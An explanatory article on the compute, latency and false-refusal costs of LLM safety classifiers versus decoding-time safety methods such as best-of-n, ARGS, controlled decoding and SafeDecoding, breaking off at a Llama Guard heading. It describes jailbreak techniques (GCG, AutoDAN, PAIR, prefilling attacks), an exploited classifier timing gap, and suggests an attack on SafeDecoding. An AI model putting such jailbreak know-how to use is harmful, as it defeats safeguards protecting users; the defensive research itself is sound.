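# Why AI developers run safety classifiers on live traffic but not safety decoding methods

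## What does a safety method add to the work of answering a request?

Developers train large language models to refuse to give dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Other safety methods run while the model is answering, and these add work to every request, including harmless ones. A *safety classifier* is a model or small add-on that scores a request or an answer for harm and can block it or pass it on for further checking. A *decoding-time method* changes which words the model produces without changing its weights, the numbers fixed in training.

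Leading developers run safety classifiers on their live products. Academic researchers have proposed a range of decoding-time safety methods, but no leading developer is known to use one in a product. The obvious possible explanation is the amount of computing these methods need. Judging that explanation requires knowing how a hosted model, which runs on servers and which users reach over the internet, turns a request into an answer.

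### From prompt to answer

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. A *forward pass* runs the text through all the model's layers and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The server draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, begins with this loop and explains that nobody serves a model this way because every step would process the whole text again.

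The server avoids reprocessing earlier tokens by keeping a *KV cache*. In each layer, the model computes two sets of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the attention mechanism uses again for all later tokens. These numbers do not change, so the server stores them and processes only the new token at each step. The cache takes up a lot of memory. By the formula in *Stream2LLM* (2026), one request of 32,000 tokens to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, needs about 4 GB, roughly a quarter of the memory needed for the model's weights at the same precision.

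A model answers a request in two phases. During *prefill* it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, since they are all known at the start, and fills the cache. During *decode* it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Chat products usually *stream* the answer, sending each piece to the user as it appears. Engineers therefore use two measures of speed, which *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green* (2025) defines. *Time to first token* is the time from the prompt's arrival to the answer's first token, and *time per output token* is the gap between one token and the next. When the prompt is long, prefill accounts for most of the wait before the first token, according to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026). A server can shorten prefill by reusing the cache from an earlier request that began with the same text, as successive turns of a conversation do.

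Decode uses the hardware poorly when it serves a single user, because the chip has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory for each token and then does comparatively little arithmetic with them. Servers therefore *batch* requests, fetching the weights once to produce the next token for each of many users. Under continuous batching, a new request can join the batch while other answers are still being generated.

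### Counting the computation

The usual rule for counting the arithmetic comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A forward pass costs about $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 4 billion parameters thus needs about 8 billion operations for every token. The fuller version of the formula has a second term, for attention:

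$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$$

$n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the number of tokens in the context and $d_{\text{model}}$ the width of the model's internal representation. In the standard design, $N$ is about $12\,n_{\text{layer}}\,d_{\text{model}}^2$, so the attention term is $n_{\text{ctx}}/(12\,d_{\text{model}})$ times the main term. For a model of width 4,096, a context of 1,000 tokens adds about 2 per cent to the total, and one of about 49,000 tokens doubles it. The short rule therefore works well for ordinary chat but poorly for very long documents.

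Mixture-of-experts models also require an adjustment. They have many copies of some blocks but send each token through only a few, say 2 out of 16, so $N$ should count only the *active parameters*, the ones a given token passes through.

In an invented example, a model with 70 billion active parameters receives a prompt of 1,000 tokens and writes an answer of 500. At two operations per parameter for each token, it performs about 210 trillion operations (1,500 × 140 billion). A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters that processes the prompt and the answer once adds 24 trillion (1,500 × 16 billion). The *inference overhead*, the extra computation as a percentage of what the unguarded model uses, is about 11 per cent, which is the ratio of the two models' sizes. A safety method that has the main model write three additional answers, so that the server can pick the best of four, adds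 another 210 trillion operations (3 × 500 × 140 billion). That is an overhead of 100 per cent, not counting the computation needed to score the answers. The same method of counting applies to any real system whose model sizes are public.

### Where a safety method can act

A classifier can check the prompt before the answer begins. Because the whole prompt is already available, the classifier can process it in a single parallel pass. The check delays the answer if the server waits for the result before starting prefill, but running it alongside prefill removes much or all of that delay.

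Decoding-time methods act between the forward pass and sampling the next token, where they may shift the probabilities or discard some candidates. They must repeat their computation at each step where they intervene, often for every token of the answer, and the next token cannot appear until that computation finishes. A method that follows several possible continuations at once also needs cache memory for each, which leaves room for fewer users in a batch.

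A classifier can also score an answer while the model is generating it, without choosing any of the words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic. After each token, the classifier uses the *prefix* (the part of the answer generated so far) to estimate how harmful the finished answer will be, and the server stops the stream if the estimate passes a threshold.

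The operator of such a system has to decide whether to hold text back until the classifier has seen it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default mode in which the server collects a chunk of the answer and scans it before releasing it, which adds some delay. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same default for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, along with an asynchronous option that sends every token at once. Under that option, Microsoft guarantees only that a warning will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, by which time the user may have read it. Small lapses in timing matter. While Sharma and colleagues were paying outsiders to attack their system, an implementation error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one attack that exploited this error looked at first like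 a complete break of the defence.

Finally, a method can wait until the answer is complete. A classifier can then process the whole text in one parallel pass, or a scoring model can compare several finished answers. Either check can use the full answer, but the user can't read any of it while it is being generated. At 50 tokens per second, the first word of a 500-token answer would appear after ten seconds.

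### Computation, delay and false refusals

Sharma and colleagues list separate requirements for a deployable safeguard: it should add only reasonable overhead and latency, let the first token arrive early and the response stream, and rarely block legitimate users. A method can do well on one requirement and badly on another, though people often group them all as "cost".

Computation and delay come apart because of the way chips work. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token in the simplest case, a model on one chip with short prompts:

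$$\text{token latency} = \max\left(\frac{p\,N}{B},\ \frac{2\,N\,b}{C}\right)$$

The left-hand entry is the time to fetch the weights, where $p$ is the number of bytes per parameter and $B$ is the memory bandwidth. The right-hand entry is the time for the arithmetic, where $b$ is the number of requests in the batch and $C$ is the number of operations the chip performs per second. The chip does both at once, so the total time is that of the slower one. Until the batch reaches $b^* = pC/(2B)$, the arithmetic finishes before the memory reads do, so additional arithmetic adds no time.

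On one of Google's chips, the TPU v5e, that point comes at about 240 requests. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 30-billion-parameter model running on 16 of these chips, with contexts of about 8,000 tokens. One decoding step takes at least 2.5 milliseconds for a batch of 4 and about 21 milliseconds for a batch of 256. Each user in the larger batch waits about eight times as long for a token, but the chips produce seven to eight times as many tokens per second in total.

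The percentage of computation that a safety method adds is a poor guide to what users will notice. Suppose a method runs a second model, as large as the first, at every step. If the second model has to wait for the first, the time per token roughly doubles. If the two run at the same time on separate chips, the computation still doubles but the speed hardly changes. Conversely, a tiny check adds almost no computation, but it makes the stream stutter if the server has to wait for its result before releasing each chunk.

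A safety method can also block harmless requests or answers, and these *false refusals* do not appear in any count of operations. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues exposed to attackers refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. They called such rates impractically high, and reducing the computation would not have lowered them. Their improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations.

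The model itself refuses some harmless requests, so a safeguard's effect is the increase in false refusals it causes, not the total. A classifier's block rate on live traffic includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the classifier's false refusal rate. Averages also hide larger effects on particular topics. The same improved version had a more noticeable effect on questions about chemistry. False refusals can also add computation and expense. Anthropic advises its business customers to retry a refused request on another of its models, which requires computing a second answer, and Microsoft bills for the tokens generated before its filter cut the answer off.

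### What counts as evidence that a developer uses a method

A developer's own statement is the firmest evidence that a method is in use. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, classifiers can interrupt an answer as it streams, starting with the Claude 4 models. The page lists this feature as "always on". Microsoft states that its Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the answer through a group of classification models.

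A test on live traffic is weaker evidence of adoption. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a "shadow deployment" of a newer Anthropic system on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The term normally means that the new system processes real requests but its verdicts do not affect users. Such a test gives realistic figures for cost and refusals but does not show whether the company later switched the system on. The figures from Sharma and colleagues are weaker evidence still, because they estimated their 23.7 per cent overhead by applying assumed token costs to a sample of past queries.

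For many methods there is neither a statement nor a test. The accurate description of such a method is *not known to be in use*, meaning that no public document shows a developer running it in a product. Saying that developers "rejected" it would also claim that someone at the company considered the method and decided against it. Developers rarely publish reasons for leaving a method out, and they do not disclose everything about how their models choose tokens. Sharma and colleagues, for example, say they omit details of their system for security reasons. The cost figures behind any such decision are probably private too, since Erdil suspects that AI companies have unreleased internal models of inference cost.

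Classifiers are also more visible to customers than decoding-time methods. When a classifier cuts off an answer, the customer's software receives a special code, which Anthropic has to document so that customers can handle it. A decoding-time method returns ordinary text, so a developer could run one for years without any customer needing to know. A lack of public mentions is therefore weaker evidence that a decoding-time method isn't in use than it would be for a classifier. It is still some evidence, because developers have an interest in describing the safeguards they run.

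Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic list feeding classifier signals directly into the model's sampling as a direction for future work, which suggests that the company has not rejected safety decoding.

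## How do decoding-time safety methods work, and what do they cost?

Decoding-time safety methods use a safety signal to guide a model's choice of words. Some generate many complete answers and keep the best one. Others score each candidate token, score short blocks of text, or shift the probabilities of only the opening words. The extra computation these methods need depends mostly on how often a second model judges the text and how much text the main model generates and discards.

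The judge is usually a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Researchers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Depending on what those people looked for, a high reward can mean that an answer is harmless, helpful or a mixture of both.

### Best-of-n

In *best-of-n*, the server samples $n$ complete answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, give the rule as

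$$y^* = \arg\max_{y' \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x, y')$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward. Best-of-n stretches the definition of a decoding-time method, since it leaves every token probability as it was and changes only which finished text the user sees.

The method works only if at least one of the sampled answers is good. If a fraction $\sigma$ of a model's answers to a request are good, the chance that $n$ samples include one is $1-(1-\sigma)^n$. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request one time in ten. Then eight samples will include a refusal 57 per cent of the time, and 32 samples 97 per cent. If the model refuses only one time in a hundred, even 64 samples will include a refusal less than half the time. When the samples do include a refusal, the reward model must still score it highest.

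Each extra draft takes as much computation to generate as the first, although the server needs to process the prompt only once because all the drafts can share its cache. The chip can generate the drafts in parallel, so the user waits about as long as the longest draft takes. The server can't start streaming an answer until the reward model has ranked the drafts.

Yuan and colleagues measured the benefit of best-of-$n$ on AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful requests, using versions of Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a reward model with 3 billion. A separate classifier counted the harmful answers. The 1-billion-parameter model answered harmfully 66 per cent of the time. Best-of-8 lowered that to 49 per cent and best-of-32 to 44 per cent, but raising $n$ to 64 brought no further gain. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 14.4 per cent to about 9.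 Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the smallest model gave harmful answers to only 4 of the 520 requests without best-of-$n$, which left very little room for improvement.

Best-of-n also inherits the reward model's mistakes. On 200 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, going from eight answers to 64 raised the average reward from 4.84 to 7.41 but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.5 to 16 per cent. Single answers were correct 27.5 per cent of the time, but that comparison is not quite fair because they were probably sampled with a less random setting. They earned more reward than the best of eight, which cannot happen on average if both come from the same distribution. On easier grade-school problems, best-of-64 raised accuracy from 32 to 57 per cent.

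### ARGS: a reward for every candidate token

Best-of-n discards all but one of its answers. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, instead apply the reward model while the answer is still being written. At each step the main model computes its usual probabilities, and the server keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens. It attaches each of them to the text so far and sends the $k$ resulting texts to the reward model. A candidate token $v$ then receives the score

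$$s(v, x_{<t}) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v])$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, $\mathrm{LM}$ is the model's own score for the token (in effect its log-probability), and $w$ is the weight of the reward. The greedy version of ARGS picks the token with the highest combined score, and a random version samples a token, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked.

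In an invented example, the model is about to answer a dangerous request. It gives "Sure" a log-probability of −0.2 (82 per cent) and "Sorry" one of −2.0 (14 per cent). The reward model rates the text ending in "Sure" at −1 and the text ending in "Sorry" at 0.5. With $w = 1.5$, "Sure" scores −1.7 and "Sorry" scores −1.25, so the answer begins with "Sorry". The server then repeats the procedure for the next token.

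The time for one step is

$$T(t) = T_{\text{LM}}(t) + k \cdot T_r(t+1)$$

where $T_{\text{LM}}$ is the main model's time and $T_r$ the reward model's. The main model runs once per token, as it would anyway, and only the reward model's work grows with $k$. That part can still be large. In their main experiment Khanov and colleagues used ten candidates and a reward model of the same size as the main one, LLaMA-7B, which means eleven passes per token instead of one.

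They timed a smaller pair of models, with a main model of 2.7 billion parameters, and report that generation time "increases only by 1.9 times", which could mean 1.9 or 2.9 times the original. Yuan and colleagues found ARGS much slower than best-of-n. With an 8-billion-parameter main model, a 3-billion-parameter reward model and two A100 graphics processors, ARGS took an average of 63 seconds per answer, compared with 7.3 seconds for best-of-64.

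Judging by the number of operations alone, ARGS should be faster than best-of-64. At two operations per parameter, ARGS with ten candidates needs about 76 billion operations for each token of the answer, assuming that it reuses its caches, while best-of-64 needs about 1,400 billion. But best-of-64 can process its 64 drafts as a batch, which keeps the chips busy, whereas ARGS has to run the main model and the reward model in turn for every token, so each sits idle while the other runs. The researchers' code may also explain part of the difference in speed.

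Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6 per cent over ordinary greedy decoding on a standard set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. That figure is partly circular because the same reward model guided the answers and scored them. As a separate check, they had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compare 300 pairs of answers, and it rated the ARGS answer at least as good in 64 per cent of them.

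In Yuan and colleagues' tests, ARGS lowered the smallest model's rate of harmful answers from 66 to 26 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for best-of-64. But ARGS also impaired reasoning, reducing the accuracy of that model's instruction-tuned version from 32 to 20 per cent on the grade-school problems and from 27.5 to 7 per cent on MATH.

One likely reason is that the reward model was trained on finished answers, but ARGS uses it to score partial ones. Khanov and colleagues found that coherence dropped when they set the reward weight $w$ too high. They suspect that a high weight favours tokens that raise the reward immediately over tokens that lead to a good answer.

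### Controlled decoding: predicting how the answer will end

A partial answer can look harmless but lead to something dangerous, or start out alarming but turn into a warning. A better guide than how the fragment looks would be a *prefix score*, an estimate of how harmful or how good the finished answer will be. Anthropic's streaming classifier makes an estimate like this after each token.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, built a predictor of this sort for controlling style and topic. They start from Bayes' rule. Let $a$ be the property that the finished text should have. The probability of the next token $x_i$, given that the text will end up with that property, is

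$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

The right-hand factor is the main model's ordinary probability. The other is the chance that a text beginning with these words will have property $a$, and a small classifier can learn to estimate this chance. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein took finished texts with known labels and gave every prefix of each text the label of the whole. While the main model writes, the classifier rates the main model's 200 most likely next tokens, and the server multiplies the two probabilities for each token and samples from the result. Because this is an approximation, FUDGE cannot guarantee that the finished text will have property $a$.

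None of the three tests of FUDGE concerned safety. In the most demanding one, GPT-2 Medium had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with the right metre, the right rhyme and a full stop at the end. The unaided model never succeeded, while a fine-tuned version succeeded 21 per cent of the time and FUDGE 44 per cent. An automatic measure of grammar fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, put this idea on a firmer mathematical footing. Their prefix score is the average reward that the answer would earn if the unmodified model finished it:

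$$V^\star(x, y^t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,r(x, [y^t, z])\,\big]$$

In this formula $y^t$ is the first $t$ tokens of the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the unmodified model and $z$ is a continuation that it might write. The server then samples each next token $z$ from

$$\pi(z \mid x, y^t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y^t)\; e^{\lambda V^\star(x,\,[y^t, z])}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the score counts. In logarithms this is the ARGS formula with a prediction about the whole answer in place of a reward for the fragment. Mudgal and colleagues prove that it strikes the best possible balance, for a given $\lambda$, between raising the expected reward and staying close to the original model's probabilities. They measure the distance from the original with the *KL divergence*, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Staying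 close matters because a model pushed too far from its own probabilities tends to write worse text in every other respect.

Computing $V^\star$ exactly would require averaging over every possible ending, which nobody can do in practice, so a second model has to learn it. FUDGE's method works here too. The main model writes complete answers, and the second model learns to predict from each prefix the reward that the complete answer earned. Mudgal and colleagues propose an alternative, CD-Q, which trains the second model to make each prefix's score equal the average score one token later, weighted by the main model's probabilities. Only the finished answer receives a real reward, and training passes that reward back to earlier prefixes. CD-Q can learn from existing answers that the main model didn't write.

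When controlled decoding is applied token by token, it must call the scorer once per token. The scorer in these experiments was as large as the main model, so it roughly doubled the computation.

Mudgal and colleagues also describe a blockwise version. The main model writes $K$ alternative blocks of $M$ tokens each, the server keeps the block with the highest prefix score, and the process starts again from there:

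$$z^M := \arg\max_{z^M_{(1)},\dots,z^M_{(K)}} V_\theta\big(x, [y^t, z^M_{(k)}]\big)$$

$V_\theta$ is the learned approximation to $V^\star$. If the model writes four alternatives for each 32-token block, it generates 128 tokens to keep 32. This discards as much text as best-of-4, but the server can send each block as soon as it is chosen, so the user waits for 32 tokens rather than the whole response.

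The researchers, then at Google, tested these methods on the XXS size of PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. One experiment rewarded only answer length, which is easy to measure without error. Blockwise decoding with 6 alternatives did as well there as best-of-50. That efficiency did not carry over to the experiment closest to safety, in which the reward stood for helpfulness and harmlessness and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. Token-by-token control improved the results only a little, while blockwise control improved them substantially but still did worse than best-of-n.

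The scorer's accuracy helps explain why. When comparing two complete answers, it matched people's preference 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for an ordinary reward model and 50 per cent for guessing. Longer blocks gave better results, but the researchers stopped at 32 tokens because beyond that the advantage over best-of-n would disappear.

When the researchers moved the scorer to a different PaLM 2 model without retraining it, it still did about as well as best-of-n. This would save an operator some work each time the main model changed. The researchers also combined blockwise decoding with DPO, a method that trains people's preferences into the weights. The combination needed 8 alternatives to match what blockwise decoding alone achieved with 32. With four alternatives, however, the DPO-trained model did equally well with blockwise decoding and with plain best-of-n, which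 leaves the shorter wait as the main advantage of blockwise decoding. Mudgal and colleagues also warn that alignment techniques did not improve safety consistently.

### SafeDecoding: steering the first two tokens

ARGS and controlled decoding intervene throughout the answer. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) intervenes only in the first few tokens, which takes much less computation. The paper examined *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. When a jailbreak succeeded, "Sure" became the most likely first token, but "Sorry" and "I", which can begin a refusal, were still near the top. Earlier research had shown that if an attacker can make the model begin by agreeing, the harmful text often follows, so changing the first few tokens might be enough to prevent it.

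The method starts with a safety-tuned copy of the model. To make it, Xu and colleagues wrote 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, let the model answer them, and used GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals. They fine-tuned the copy on these refusals, at most 72 in total. Fine-tuning took less than a minute per model because they trained only a small set of additional weights.

When a request arrives, both the original and the copy process it. The server goes down the two lists of likeliest tokens until they have at least five tokens in common, and considers only those shared tokens. It gives each one the value

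$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the original's probability, $p'$ is the copy's, and $\alpha$ is 3. Suppose that the original gives "Sure" 80 per cent and "I" (the start of "I cannot") 10 per cent, and that the copy gives them 10 and 80. "Sure" gets 0.8 + 3(0.1 − 0.8) = −1.3, and "I" gets 0.1 + 3(0.8 − 0.1) = 2.2. These are no longer probabilities, but the experiments mostly took the top-ranked token, so only the order mattered. On a harmless request the two models should largely agree, and the formula changes little. After two tokens the copy drops out and the original finishes the answer alone.

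Xu and colleagues tested the method on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each, against six kinds of attack. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters to add to the prompt. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite them. SAP30 is a collection of semi-automatically written attack prompts, DeepInception is a template, and the sixth attack uses jailbreak templates that people had shared online.

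The researchers also tested several other defences, including *Self-Examination*, which other researchers had proposed in 2023. Once an answer is complete, Self-Examination uses the same model to check it for harmful content and replaces any answer classified as harmful with a stock apology. It is the most useful comparison here because it is a simple safety classifier. The table gives the results for Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training, and for Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model.

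| | No defence | SafeDecoding | Self-Examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna: GCG success | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Vicuna: AutoDAN success | 88% | 0% | 4% |
| Vicuna: PAIR success | 88% | 4% | 12% |
| Vicuna: DeepInception success | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Vicuna: SAP30 success | 83% | 9% | 16% |
| Vicuna: shared templates success | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| Vicuna: time per token | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Vicuna: MT-Bench score | 6.70 | 6.63 | 6.48 |
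| Llama 2: time per token | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| Llama 2: MT-Bench score | 6.38 | 6.07 | 1.31 |

Llama 2 was harder to attack even without SafeDecoding. GCG worked on it 32 per cent of the time and the other attacks 18 per cent or less. With SafeDecoding, no attack succeeded more than 4 per cent of the time. On MT-Bench, which grades the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10, SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's score by about 1 per cent and Llama 2's by about 5 per cent. Answers also had slightly less depth on a second benchmark.

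Self-Examination was slower on both models, and on Llama 2 it was useless in practice. The score of 1.31 means that it replaced most harmless answers with an apology. But a 7-billion-parameter chat model answering a yes-or-no question is a poor substitute for a classifier trained for the job, so this result is not evidence against classifiers in general.

Xu and colleagues also tried using their safety-tuned copy as a classifier. On Vicuna it let through 98 per cent of the DeepInception attacks and 70 per cent of AutoDAN's. On Llama 2 it made almost no difference, because the copy often answered the request instead of classifying it. Letting the copy write whole answers stopped most attacks but cut Vicuna's MT-Bench score to 3.46, because it also refused harmless requests. The copy was therefore far more useful for steering two tokens than for classifying requests or writing whole answers.

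The low timing figures may not hold for all workloads. They are ratios of average time per token, measured on ten prompts per attack and 20 harmless ones. The copy is used in only two decoding steps, but it must first process the entire prompt because its altered weights produce different keys and values. With a long prompt and a short answer, that second prefill would be a large part of the total work.

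The measure of attack success is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if the answer contained a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method counts an answer as safe even if the model refuses and then complies, which they report happened in 31 of 250 answers. They partly make up for this by also having GPT-4 rate the harm of each answer from 1 to 5. With SafeDecoding, Vicuna's average ratings were between 1.08 and 1.44 for the six attacks.

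The method also depends on the main model having learned to refuse. Even with the method, Dolphin, which its maker deliberately left uncensored, complied with 64 per cent of PAIR's attacks and every DeepInception attack.

Finally, the tests used fixed attacks, none of them designed to defeat SafeDecoding in particular. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might learn to bypass it, and suggest randomly varying $\alpha$ and the number of steered tokens. An obvious attack to try would be a prompt that persuades the model to open with a polite refusal and then continue "in character".

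### Methods of 2025 and 2026

The SafeDecoding results are now dated. They come from 2023 models such as Vicuna and Llama 2, and newer research has moved in other directions.

Yuan and colleagues, whose measurements of best-of-n and ARGS appear above, made them while testing a method of their own called SEA. It begins with a complete draft and treats the model's raw scores for every position as numbers that it can adjust. At each iteration it nudges all of them at once in the direction that increases

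$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\, r(x, y)$$

which is high for text that the original model finds likely and the reward model likes. It adds a little random noise, repeats this 10 to 50 times and turns the final scores into words. On the 8-billion-parameter model, SEA took 4.7 to 9.2 seconds per answer, about the same as best-of-64, and lowered harmful answers from 14.4 per cent to between 3.9 and 6.7. It also raised accuracy on both mathematics benchmarks. The paper's timings do not include the unguarded model, so they give no overhead. Since SEA revises the entire answer together, the user can see none of it until the last iteration.

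The SEA experiments also show a weakness in methods that rely on an answer's opening. In a *prefilling attack*, the attacker supplies the first few words of the answer, for example "Sure, here is", and the model continues from them. Yuan and colleagues found that best-of-32 became less effective as they supplied more words, because all 32 drafts continued from the same harmful opening. The attack never succeeded against the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model with SEA. They did not try it on SafeDecoding, but SafeDecoding seems likely to have trouble with it because it acts on only the first two tokens.

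Several recent papers discuss *speculative decoding*, which operators use to make models faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The server keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check and discards the rest. Standard speculative decoding does not change what the large model would write. According to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), Google uses the technique in products including the AI Overviews in its search engine.

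Safety methods that shift token probabilities make speculative decoding less effective. Speculative decoding saves time when the draft model correctly predicts the large model's output, and those predictions fail more often if a safety method changes that output. *SafeSpec* (2026) raises this objection to many effective decoding-time defences, and adds that the extra computation some of them need cancels the speed gain entirely. An operator that already uses speculative decoding would therefore lose speed in addition to running the method's own computation. A method like ARGS would interfere with the predictions at every token, whereas SafeDecoding would interfere only at the first two.

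Newer designs try to build the safety check into speculative decoding. SafeSpec attaches a small safety classifier to the large model's internal values, so the same pass that checks the draft tokens for quality also checks them for harm. The paper describes the overhead as negligible.

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses a small model that already has the desired safety training as the draft model. The server combines the small model's probabilities with the large one's and tracks how often the draft tokens match the combined choice. It uses this match rate to estimate whether a jailbreak is under way, and switches between a scheme that favours usefulness and one that favours safety. The paper reports that generation is faster with this defence than without it.

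Some versions of speculative decoding accept draft tokens less strictly to gain speed. *Secure Speculative Decoding*, from October 2026, found that this hardly affected ordinary benchmarks but made attacks succeed much more often. Its method corrects only the positions in the answer that cause most of the damage. This cut the success of jailbreaks and of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model processes) by up to 92.4 per cent and kept 99.8 per cent of the speed-up.

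The baseline for those figures appears to be existing speculative decoding, which the researchers had just shown to be less safe. The figures show how little overhead it takes to repair an accelerated model's safety, but they are weaker evidence of how much safer the result is than an unaccelerated model. Still, time per token looks like a much smaller obstacle for the 2025 and 2026 designs than it was for ARGS.

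### What Google has disclosed

In "Controlled Decoding", Mudgal and colleagues at a leading AI developer tested a decoding-time method on the company's models. They discuss how often an operator would have to retrain the scorer in production, but they do not report using the method in a product.

Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* describes a partial exception to the general statement that no leading developer is known to use a decoding-time safety method in a product. According to this public explainer, the app drafts several versions of a response, checks each one for safety against Google's policies, and ranks the remaining drafts by quality. The user sees the highest-scoring one or more. This is best-of-n with a safety filter applied before the ranking. The explainer dates from July 2024. Google still had it online in August 2026, but that does not confirm that the app still works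 this way.

Google does not disclose how many drafts the app wrote. Even one additional draft doubles the work of decoding, far more than the 3 to 7 per cent of extra time that Xu and colleagues measured for SafeDecoding. Google was evidently willing to do that much extra computation at the time. The extra drafts served to make answers better as well as safer, because the safety check only removed drafts from consideration and the app chose among the rest by quality. The check judges finished text, as a classifier does. The explainer mentions no method that changes token probabilities for safety, so ARGS, token-by-token controlled decoding and SafeDecoding are still not known to be in use.

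## How do moderation models and reasoning monitors check requests and answers?

Websites were using classifiers to filter user posts long before chatbots became popular, and AI developers began by borrowing those tools. The older classifiers learn what to flag from labelled examples. Newer ones are language models that receive a list of forbidden categories, or a written policy, along with the text to check. Their rules are much easier to change, but each check is usually slower or more expensive.

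### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

OpenAI offers developers a free Moderation API that scores a text for several kinds of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind it. OpenAI took a small GPT model and replaced its last layer, which normally gives the probabilities of the next token, with eight small networks. Each network estimates the probability that the text belongs to a particular category. Five categories are broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three cover severe cases such as sexual content involving minors. Since the model writes no text, each check takes a single parallel pass.

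Training data was harder to get, because most traffic is harmless. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04 per cent included self-harm and 0.017 per cent included hateful threats, so annotators labelling random prompts would find very few examples of either. The researchers instead used their latest model to score a large batch of real traffic. Annotators then labelled some random texts, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In a test of this procedure, about 40 per cent of the selected texts were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4 per cent of randomly chosen ones. For the rarest categories, the researchers also had GPT-3 write examples.

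The rarity of harmful content also makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose a classifier catches every self-harm prompt and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. At the rate above, 10,000 prompts include 4 about self-harm. The classifier would flag those 4 and about 100 harmless ones, so an operator that blocked every flagged prompt would turn away about 25 harmless requests for each harmful one.

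A classifier can also learn false patterns from its training examples. An early version of OpenAI's model rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples, many of which put either a group of people or an object into the same insulting sentence. They measured the effect with AUPRC, a score from 0 to 1 that combines *precision* (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and *recall* (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags). The new examples raised the score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, but some bias remained.

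According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a more basic limitation is that a classifier of this kind never receives the policy it enforces. It has to infer the policy from labelled examples, so changing a rule means retraining the classifier.

OpenAI's newer moderation model handles images as well as text and covers 13 categories, according to the company's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). When the model was released in September 2024, its accuracy on text varied widely by category, with an AUPRC of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

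OpenAI's customers can now request moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer. The scores do not alter or stop the answer, and if the answer is streamed, they arrive only once it is complete. OpenAI advises customers not to block content automatically when it is flagged, because even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. The Moderation API therefore protects users only if the customer's software acts on the scores.

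### Filters on hosted models

Microsoft, by contrast, applies its own classifiers to the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. It also offers a separate moderation tool, Azure AI Content Safety, which in 2023 rated text from 0 to 6 for severity in four categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. A severity scale lets an operator block only the worst content in one category and be stricter in another.

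Google checks drafts in the Gemini app for safety. It also has Perspective API, a tool from its Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for qualities such as toxicity, insults and threats. Researchers often use the tool as a baseline for moderation models, although Jigsaw designed it for comment sections.

### Llama Guard

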